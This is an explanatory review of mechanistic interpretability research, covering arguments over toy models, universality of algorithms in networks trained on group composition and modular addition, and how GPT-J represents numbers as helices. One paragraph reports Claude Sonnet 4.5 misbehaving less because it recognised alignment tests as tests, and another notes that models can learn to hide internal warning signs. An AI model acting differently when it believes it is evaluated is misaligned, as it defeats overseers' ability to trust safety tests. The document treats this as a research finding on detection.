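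The other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and Gao wants knowledge that will still apply. People who know why a safety technique works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. A commenter under the post adds that if developers train a model against an internal warning sign, they may teach it to hide the sign. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade, and would give developers a better chance of fixing the cause.

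Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. One test is to describe in words when a feature is active, predict its activations from the description, and put the predicted values into the network to see whether it still performs well. Another is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Nanda and colleagues ran a test of this general kind on the modulus-113 network, replacing most of its neurons with formulas, and the result was much better. This contrast is a good reason to start with small networks, but it also shows how much work remains.

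As evidence of progress, Gao compares two studies of language models. In 2022, researchers explained how a model chooses the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the MLPs. Gao's team has since trained models in which most of the weights are zero, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to explain, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models.

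Gao does not expect this method to scale to the largest models, but argues that it could still be crucial. The next goal is a fully explained equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, from 2018. Studying it might reveal recurring patterns that researchers could use to build better tools for a model the size of GPT-2, and then for larger ones. This argument assumes that each model shares principles with the next size up, which is much easier to believe than that findings carry over directly from modular addition to a current chatbot. One commenter would start with smaller, one-layer toy models and move to two layers, then four, only after fully understanding each size.

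Olah argues for starting with small pieces for a different reason, which is that people who start with the big questions are easily fooled. For example, an image-recognition network may have a feature for dog heads in one layer. A researcher who looks for it one layer earlier will seem to find it there too, because that layer's features for snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well. If a circuit is small enough, a claim about what it does becomes a mathematical question. Olah hopes to check larger claims by breaking them down into claims about circuits, much as programmers can fall back on machine instructions even though they rarely think in them.

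However, the small pieces Olah studied were mostly parts of real image-recognition networks rather than whole networks trained on toy tasks. The argument therefore supports studying small parts of a network more than it supports studying small models.

The most ambitious goal in Olah's essay is to be able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate people. Such a claim has to cover every input, including unfamiliar ones. A complete list of the model's features might give researchers a finite set to work through. Olah describes this as highly speculative and thinks it would require solving superposition first.

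One commenter under Gao's post argues that people can't fully understand AI systems, because these systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold. Looking up only the relevant parts wouldn't help much, the commenter argues, because to be certain of even one answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of these projects, but objects to justifying them by the goal of full understanding, which the commenter thinks is probably impossible.

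### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda led the work that uncovered the Clock and now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. Nanda's expectations had already shifted by July, when Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, summarised the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

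The team's favourite example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. According to Google DeepMind, researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted the difference from its activations. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers exposed a serious problem with the model's safety evaluation even though they had only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

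The team's own experience supported this. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few readable features. At first, the researchers tried to make the rewritten activations match the originals more closely. They succeeded, but did not know what the improvement meant because nobody could say how small the error had to be. They learned more once they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

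The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that this has only recently become practical, because current models show behaviours, such as recognising when they are being tested, that researchers could previously only speculate about.

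Toy models do poorly by this standard. Google DeepMind warns that they are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise", and says the same of small language models such as GPT-2 Small. It doesn't rule out such projects, but wants researchers to make a better case for their relevance. In an earlier interview, Nanda raised a similar worry about people who build elegant theories on toy models and never check them on the language models they care about. Researchers can address that worry by doing the check.

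The team thinks that a language model contains some clear structure, which drives its behaviour in broad terms, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. This would explain why toy models mislead. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure and very little on the rest. In the modulus-113 network, what the Clock left unexplained was mostly noise. If the unexplained part of a language model improves its performance, methods that succeed by ignoring that part will have a limit that the toy model did not reveal.

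One critic of the announcement replied that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another researcher answered that most progress comes from incremental work. The philosophical disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the team agrees that some researchers should do basic science and claims only that the next researcher to join would probably do more good elsewhere. Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, also takes a middle position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He expects deep causal theories to prove useful in interpretability, as they have in other sciences, but urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of only toy ones.

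The pragmatic approach also needs an argument for transfer, because its proxy tasks use today's models to prepare for later ones. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, at least if they arrive soon, while Gao expects them to look very different. If Gao is right, evidence from current models has less of an advantage over evidence from small networks.

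### Are toy problems easier in kind?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, makes an objection that would apply even if toy models closely resembled language models. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Casper divides mechanistic interpretability into coming up with a hypothesis about the program a network is running and then testing it. Testing may not be so difficult, but coming up with the hypothesis resembles program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs from a description or examples of what they should do. At the time, program synthesis had failed to scale to large problems.

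A person can do the difficult step by hand on a toy task because the task has a simple solution. But people use neural networks for tasks where they can't write down a solution. On this view, explaining how a network does modular addition skips the part of the problem that makes language models hard. Casper compares it to writing simple search and addition programs by hand and calling that progress on automatic program synthesis. Casper sees automating the search for hypotheses as the only hope for making such work practical.

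In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that interpretability has to involve program synthesis, and pointed out that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Casper agreed about science but thought the point might not apply to interpretability, because its toy problems seem fundamentally easier than real ones and six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Casper also said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that engineers benefit from theoretical and exploratory work all the time, though often indirectly.

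A method that relies on a person guessing the answer has not been tested on cases where people can't guess. This is a strong objection to using toy models as a test bench, but a weaker one to using them as a source of hypotheses. If language models do reuse mechanisms from small networks, researchers can look for those mechanisms first and skip much of the search.

Casper may also overestimate how easy the toy cases are, because a network can perform a simple task in a way that is hard to work out. Any programmer can write a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder, but the modulus-113 network does something quite different, and Nanda and colleagues had to find it in the weights. ARC's 432-weight network is a better counterexample, because its task is trivial to program and ARC still can't fully explain how the network does it. Part of Casper's case is also out of date. Casper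 cited the limited success of language models at translating between programming languages, and they have become far better at this since 2023. Better AI tools could make the search for hypotheses much easier, although a network's weights are still harder to read than any programming language.

### What the disagreement turns on

Most of these disputes depend on a few questions that researchers can investigate. The most basic is universality, or whether networks converge on similar solutions. Olah's catalogue of features would be valuable only if they do, and Google DeepMind's worry about quirks is that they don't. If small networks trained on the same task already learned different algorithms, there would be little reason to expect any one of them in a language model.

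Even if every small network learned the same mechanism, it would remain unclear how much that mechanism depends on the task and the training data. The modulus-113 network received numbers as bare symbols and had nothing else to learn, while a language model receives them as digits in sentences about prices, dates and football scores. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raises the related possibility that researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation that covers all of it.

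The two camps draw different conclusions from superposition. Olah treats it as the main obstacle to finding the orderly structure researchers hope for. Google DeepMind reports that sparse autoencoders, the most popular attempt to undo it, leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Toy models help with this problem only if they contain the same kind of superposition as language models.

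The work needed to prove guarantees matters mostly to researchers who aim for full understanding. Researchers don't need a proof to find out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested, but they do need something close to one to claim that a model will never lie. If the work needed for such a proof grows too quickly with the size of the network, full understanding would lose its most distinctive benefit. Gao's argument that it improves debugging would remain, but full understanding would then have to compete with methods that take less work on the same practical tasks.

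## Do different networks learn the same algorithm for the same task?

Small networks that learn the same task usually share a general strategy but differ in how they implement it. Researchers took several years to work this out, partly because they kept publishing conflicting explanations of nearly identical networks. They have compared networks most closely on two tasks, composing permutations and adding numbers modulo a prime.

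### Composing permutations by multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would work for every finite group, with the Clock as one example. Their main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and composes the 120 permutations of five objects. It reads two permutations, a and b, and has to output their product, ab. They proposed that it does this in three steps:

1. Look up a matrix for each input in an irreducible representation, ρ. This gives ρ(a) and ρ(b).
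2. Multiply the two matrices. By the definition of a representation, the result is ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, then add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum, the trace, is the score for c.

If c is the right answer, multiplying by the inverse of its matrix leaves the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. No other matrix in the representation has a higher trace, so no wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

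For example, in the two-dimensional representation of the permutations of ABC, the identity has a trace of 2, each of the three swaps has a trace of 0, and the two permutations that move all three letters have a trace of −1. If the right answer is the permutation that turns ABC into BCA, it scores 2, the swaps score 0 and the other two candidates score −1. The network can increase the right answer's lead by adding scores from the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The totals become 3, −1 and 0, so the lead over the next-best candidate grows from 2 to 3.

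In modular addition, where the matrices are rotations, the trace for candidate c is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score. Each frequency is a separate irreducible representation, and a network that combines several frequencies adds their traces.

Chughtai and colleagues found good evidence for parts of this. The network's embedding tables used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for the sign representation and sixteen for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices in the standard representation. The researchers also recovered the standard representation's matrices for ab almost exactly from the neurons' activations. When they deleted the part of the activations that encoded these matrices, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But that part accounted for only 11% of the variation in the relevant neurons. Most of the rest depended on ρ(a) and ρ(b)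 separately, and the researchers worked out how the ReLU turns these into a product only in the one-dimensional case.

They then asked how far the explanation holds across networks, and distinguished two forms of universality. In the strong form, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. In the weak form, they follow the same principles, but the details are somewhat arbitrary.

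The results supported only the weak form. The algorithm fitted networks trained on seven different groups, with and without attention, but the choice of representations varied between random seeds. The permutations of five objects have six irreducible representations that a network could use. Across 50 seeds, most networks used two, typically sign and standard, some used more, and none used the six-dimensional one. The networks also learned their representations in different orders. A researcher can therefore list every circuit that might appear, but has to examine a particular network to find out which ones it learned.

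Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, so they were puzzled by the two of the six that have 4 × 4 matrices. Networks learned the standard one far more often than the other, even though the other gives better performance for the same total size of weights.

### Sorting permutations by cosets

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task. In their account, each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular coset. They concluded that the network doesn't multiply matrices, except in the trivial 1 × 1 case of the sign representation.

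Suppose someone lays five cards in a row and shuffles them twice, and we want to know whether the card that starts in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first shuffle moves our card to some position, and the second moves whichever card is in a certain position to position 1. Our card ends up in position 1 exactly when these two positions are the same.

A neuron can compare the two positions with one addition. For positions 1 to 5, the first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 4 and the second takes the card from position 4, the contributions are 2 and −2, which cancel. If the second shuffle takes the card from position 2 instead, the sum is 4 and the neuron becomes active. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect mismatches that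 give a negative sum.

When either neuron is active, the card is not in position 1, and the output weights favour the candidates that put it somewhere else. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together the answers identify the permutation. The shuffles that move a given card to a given position form a coset, which gives the account its name. Some neurons use the cosets of less obvious subgroups in the same way.

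Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For over 99% of neurons, grouping the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup made the neuron's values more uniform, and for most of these neurons the values within each coset were almost identical. Removing the neurons without this property did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

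Stander and colleagues also made changes to the network whose effects the coset account predicts. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions should not affect accuracy, because sums of zero stay at zero, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should prevent the contributions from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which doesn't set negative sums to zero, lowered the loss. They saw no reason why this would improve a network that multiplies matrices.

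They could explain most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence, too. For five cards, the trace in the standard representation equals the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network could compute this number by multiplying matrices or by checking the cards one at a time, so the scores can't show which method it uses.

### What both accounts missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that makes both accounts partly right. The matrices for the permutations of ABC are the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, and each one permutes the triangle's corners. Larger groups have similar sets of points. In networks trained on the permutations of four objects, the researchers found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights. For five objects, the standard representation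 permutes five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space.

Each neuron is associated with two of these corners, p and q, and tests whether the product of the inputs moves q to p. It compares the corner to which one input moves q with the corner that the other input would move to p. The neuron subtracts one corner's height from the other's, measuring both along a direction shared by all the neurons for that representation. If the two compared corners are the same, the difference is zero and the neuron stays inactive. If the neuron is active, its output weights count most heavily against the candidates that move q to p.

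This is the card test again, with the corners' heights replacing the numbers from −4 to 4. It uses an irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues said, because the corners move according to the representation's matrices. It also treats all permutations in a coset alike, as Stander and colleagues said, because a coset consists of all the permutations that move a given corner to the same place.

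According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier accounts described single neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU as a black box. Stander and colleagues required a neuron's two inputs to cancel in the right cases, but many sets of numbers meet this condition, including some that also nearly cancel in the wrong cases and would make a poor network. Their account also left the output weights mostly unspecified and did not mention the bias, a constant that the network adds to each candidate's score.

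The corners also explain why networks learned the standard representation more often than the other representation with 4 × 4 matrices. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of corners. The standard representation needs at least 5 corners, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 corners and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the fewer corners a representation needs, the more often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned it.

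Wu and colleagues then turned their explanation into a compact proof. If a network followed the explanation exactly, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds each wrong answer's would depend only on how the two answers differ, not on which permutations were the input. A verifier can therefore check an idealised version of the network by running it once. It then bounds how far the real network departs from the idealised one, and counts the inputs for which the departure is too small to change the answer.

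The researchers trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects, and the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The time saved is modest because there are only 14,400 inputs, but it would grow with the size of the group. The researchers could not get a useful accuracy bound from the earlier explanations alone, and the verifier they built from the coset account returned a bound of 0% for every network.

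The new verifier also returned 0% for about half the networks, although nearly all the networks answered every input correctly. Wu and colleagues traced many of these failures to real differences in the weights. In some networks, the neurons did not share a single direction for measuring height. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had ended at a worse solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. Excluding both kinds left 55% of the networks, with an average guarantee of 91.7%.

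Even with a fixed task, architecture and training method, the best explanation covers only about half of the 100 networks. All 100 fit the older, looser descriptions, in which neurons use single representations and respond to cosets. Without attempting a proof, the researchers might not have noticed that about half of the networks work differently.

The proofs also cast doubt on Stander and colleagues' interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and got results in the same direction. Such interventions can rule out an explanation, but passing them is weak evidence for it. A bound of 0% isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since a better verifier might prove a higher bound from the same explanation.

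A LessWrong post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compares the two older accounts on a pair of groups with 104 elements each, whose irreducible representations have identical traces. The network's activations often revealed the answer's coset, but no better than the representations the network was already using, as one would expect from Wu and colleagues' account. However, the test covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. The card-tracking neurons rely on subgroups that are not normal, so the test left out the most distinctive part of the coset account. The post also reports that networks took about twice as long to learn one group as the other, which neither account predicts.

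### Adding numbers by the Pizza method

Researchers also disagreed about whether a small change in architecture leads to a different algorithm for modular addition. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both networks added modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. But the Clock algorithm requires products of cosines and sines, which attention heads can't compute when their attention is fixed.

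The Pizza method starts by averaging the two points for a and b, which takes only addition. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on a single line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

The network then doubles the midpoint's angle, w(a + b)/2, to get w(a + b). Some midpoints are half a turn away, on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling makes that a full turn, which leaves the result unchanged. One way to double an angle t is to compute |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks use a more elaborate version, which Yip and colleagues later explained as adding up rectangles.

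Finally, the network compares the doubled angle with the angle for each candidate c, as in the Clock. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, which doesn't affect the right answer.

In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, with frequency 1, the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees and 0.90 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is the same as 102.9, the angle for 2. The sum 6 + 3 also makes 2, and its midpoint is on the same line but only 0.22 from the centre. The Pizza therefore gives the right answer a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, whereas the Clock would give it 1 both times. With frequency 2, 6 + 3 scores 0.90 and 5 + 4 scores 0.62. Combining frequencies compensates for the Pizza's low scores, a problem the Clock doesn't have, because numbers that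 are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time and deleting the others. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With only its three main circles, the fixed-attention network got 91.4% of sums right, while the standard transformer got all of them right with three circles.

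They also measured how the correct answer's logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. If a network averages the embeddings, the two responses should match, because averaging treats both inputs alike. In the Clock, each response depends on the other input's position, so the two can differ. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

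Next, they trained many networks with attention set at various points between fixed and fully learned. Networks with little learned attention mostly used the Pizza, and those with more used the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

These comparisons left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. The other embeddings looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later work. Some of the curves may come from ordinary circular embeddings, since plotting waves of different frequencies against one another also produces looping curves.

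### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods carry out the same broader strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical result for splitting a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to one coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and only 10 is in both.

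This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 or 113 can't be factored like this, so addition modulo a prime has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are next to each other on the circle at a given frequency.

With a modulus of 7 and frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order, so the right answer, 2, is between 1 and 3. With frequency 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so 2 is between 5 and 6. The score from each frequency is positive only for 2 and its two neighbours, so 2 is the only number with a positive score from both.

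McCracken and colleagues proved that if each neuron's input is a sum of waves of one frequency, then each first-layer neuron is active only on an approximate coset. Neurons in later layers respond to combinations of these approximate cosets. They tested the assumption on transformers and on networks without attention, with one to four layers and with both prime and composite moduli. The waves fitted well in all these settings, whether the network had the kind of attention that Zhong and colleagues associated with the Clock or the kind they associated with the Pizza.

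The theory also gives an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. If the network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosine scores, then with probability at least r the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2r)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus, and δ is the required lead per frequency. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies are enough for at least an even chance of a lead of 0.1 per frequency. The modulus-113 network that Nanda and colleagues explained in detail used five. For a modulus of one million, 12 are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues trained networks over a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

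Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding table are an exception, because they use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding either a layer or an embedding table greatly reduces the number of frequencies used. The logarithmic rule therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

McCracken and colleagues compare their result to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of connected points. Programmers can implement it with different data structures, so the compiled programs look different but follow the same plan. The researchers also suggest that networks trained on permutations follow the approximate-coset plan, because ordinary cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They offer this as a conjecture to be tested on other mathematical groups.

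### Were the Clock and the Pizza ever different?

In December 2025, several of the same researchers argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) that the two kinds of transformer share a plan and also represent the sums in the same way.

The researchers grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted each group's pre-ReLU values for every pair of inputs. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the points would form a circle, because each sum would have one position. If attention had only averaged the inputs, the points would fill a disc. Hundreds of networks with fixed attention and hundreds with learned attention mostly produced discs. So did the Clock network they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection. That network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and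 colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. The evidence is strong for the networks they studied, but all of these added modulo 59, so it doesn't directly settle how Nanda and colleagues' modulus-113 network works. The two architectures also showed small but statistically significant differences. Zhong and colleagues' two networks still respond differently to small changes, even if this no longer shows that they use different algorithms.

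The result does affect the explanation of where the multiplication happens. Nanda and colleagues attributed much of it to attention, but if the neurons receive only sums of waves, the ReLU must do most of the multiplying. The final scores would look the same either way, so the evidence for the five frequencies and the sum of cosines would still hold. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes a similar arrangement in both architectures, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and the Clock's products in later layers and the logits. This fits Yip and colleagues' finding that the Clock formula describes the complete logits of Pizza networks better than the Pizza formula does.

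A network without attention does produce a different shape when it receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality, because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. By that standard, two networks can share a representation even though the torus keeps the positions of a and b separate and the disc keeps only their sum.

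### Why training finds representations

All of this evidence comes from examining trained networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, instead proved that for any finite group, training makes each neuron's weights converge, with probability one, to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different).

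The theorem also covers each neuron's weights. Each set of weights corresponds to a matrix within the representation, and this matrix ends up with rank one, so two vectors are enough to describe it. The output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed both patterns in their trained networks.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU.
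- Training uses the full table of products, so there are no unseen examples and the theorem does not cover grokking.
- The weights start at random and follow gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.
- The analysis separates the direction of each neuron's weights from their size. The directions settle while the network's scores are still small, and the sizes grow later.

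For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, He and colleagues could also say which representation each neuron ends up with. The one that is strongest in the neuron at the start almost always suppresses the others exponentially fast. Across many neurons, the remaining representations are spread evenly over all the available frequencies.

This gives a reason for the mixed verdict Chughtai and colleagues reached in 2023. The task determines the list of possible representations, and the random starting weights determine which one each neuron learns. The theorem doesn't explain why many networks keep only a few frequencies, since it predicts that a large network of this kind will use all of them. This prediction agrees with the exception McCracken and colleagues found for networks without an embedding table.

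*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) partly explains why the solution uses so few dimensions. Spreading 97 answers as far apart as possible would take 96 dimensions, while a circle takes two. The extra dimensions lower the loss only slightly and require much larger weights, so the circle is the better solution once weight decay is strong enough. The analysis suggests that the output weights form a circle first and then cause the embeddings to align with it. But it assumes that the network is already confined to a single plane, whereas most trained networks use several circles. McCracken and colleagues found that single-frequency solutions are rare because they separate the answers poorly.

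### What an abstract description leaves out

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail has to match. Every successful addition network adds correctly, so that similarity doesn't explain how any of them work. Nearly every addition network that McCracken and colleagues examined intersects approximate cosets, which explains part of the method. But probably no two networks trained from different seeds would both use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Chughtai and colleagues called their result evidence against strong universality, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that theirs restores the hypothesis, but they are mostly describing different levels of detail.

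The broader descriptions hold for more networks because they are less specific. The approximate-coset description, for example, fits the fixed-attention network and the standard transformer equally well, but it does not predict which sums either will get wrong when damaged. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network, the fixed-attention network failed on pairs of numbers certain distances apart, while the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

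Proofs also depend on the details of each network. Wu and colleagues' verifier requires a list of which representation and which set of corners each neuron uses, and the researchers had to extract this list from each network separately. Their general theory guided the search, but they could not have used it to predict that the proof would fail for about half the networks.

This makes the weaker version of the transfer argument, that small networks and language models share principles, more plausible than the version that they share mechanisms. A researcher studying a language model has good reason to look for waves and irreducible representations where the task has the structure of a group. The small networks are much less useful for predicting which ones the model uses, how its neurons combine them, or when the combination will fail.

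## Do language models add numbers the way the small networks do?

Language models do part of what the small networks do. Several place numbers on circles and use more than one circle at a time, as the modulus-113 network does. But the circles fit decimal notation rather than the task's modulus. Researchers have only partly worked out how the models compute the sum of two numbers.

The tasks also differ. In addition modulo 113, 70 + 60 equals 17, but a language model asked for an ordinary sum has to answer 130. Positions on a circle seem poorly suited to representing numbers for ordinary addition, because numbers a full turn apart share the same position.

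### Circles for decimal numbers

Language model researchers usually describe a circle by its period, the number of steps in one full turn. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. On a circle of period 2, the position shows only whether the number is even or odd.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a version of GPT-2 with extra training relied on such features to add, but its evidence for larger models without such training was preliminary. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark then studied three such models with between 6 and 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama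 98.0%. All three models take each of these numbers as a single token, so their input, like the modulus-113 network's, doesn't show the separate digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that a model represents a number a by the vector

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of constants, fitted separately for each layer, that turns the nine numbers in the brackets into a vector as long as the model's activations. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which goes around a circle while the plain term a moves it steadily along an axis. With four periods, four circles share the same axis.

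When the researchers broke GPT-J's number vectors into waves, the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. Period 100 was also strong, but they chose it partly because people write numbers in base 10. All four periods divide 100, so in the terms used for the small networks, they are the frequencies 50, 20, 10 and 1 for addition modulo 100. One difference from the small networks is that numbers with the same last digit share a point on the period-10 circle and form an exact coset, while a prime modulus such as 113 allows only approximate cosets.

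### How much the helix explains

To check whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark copied activations from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum a + b and saved the vector at a. Then they ran it on a different sum, a′ + b, replaced the vector at a′ with the saved one, and measured how much the logit for the answer to a + b rose. They repeated the test with a vector computed from the fitted formula in place of the saved one.

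At the best layer, the saved vector raised the logit by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The circles without the plain term a raised it by 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09, and the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13. The helix still worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting it.

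The helix formula explains other arithmetic less well. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix recovered 5.16 of a possible 7.86, less than the 6.65 recovered by the nine directions in which the model's number vectors vary most. The vectors therefore contain something that GPT-J uses to multiply and that the helix leaves out.

The researchers then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Only 20 of the 448 attention heads matter much. GPT-J still answers 80% of the prompts correctly when all but about 1% of the neurons are held at their average values.

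Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the Clock, but they could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), but this is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza and other circular methods. The evidence shows that GPT-J starts with circles for a and b and ends with circles for a + b, which several algorithms could do.

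The fit is also looser than in the small network. When the researchers replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of the performance those neurons provide. A similar test did not reduce the modulus-113 network's accuracy. In Llama, the helix for a + b explained less than it did in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use other methods as well.

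### Why GPT-J is so often wrong by ten

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in another 28%. The Clock's scoring rule would produce this pattern. Suppose each circle gives a candidate answer the cosine of its angle from the right answer, and all four circles count equally:

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
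|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
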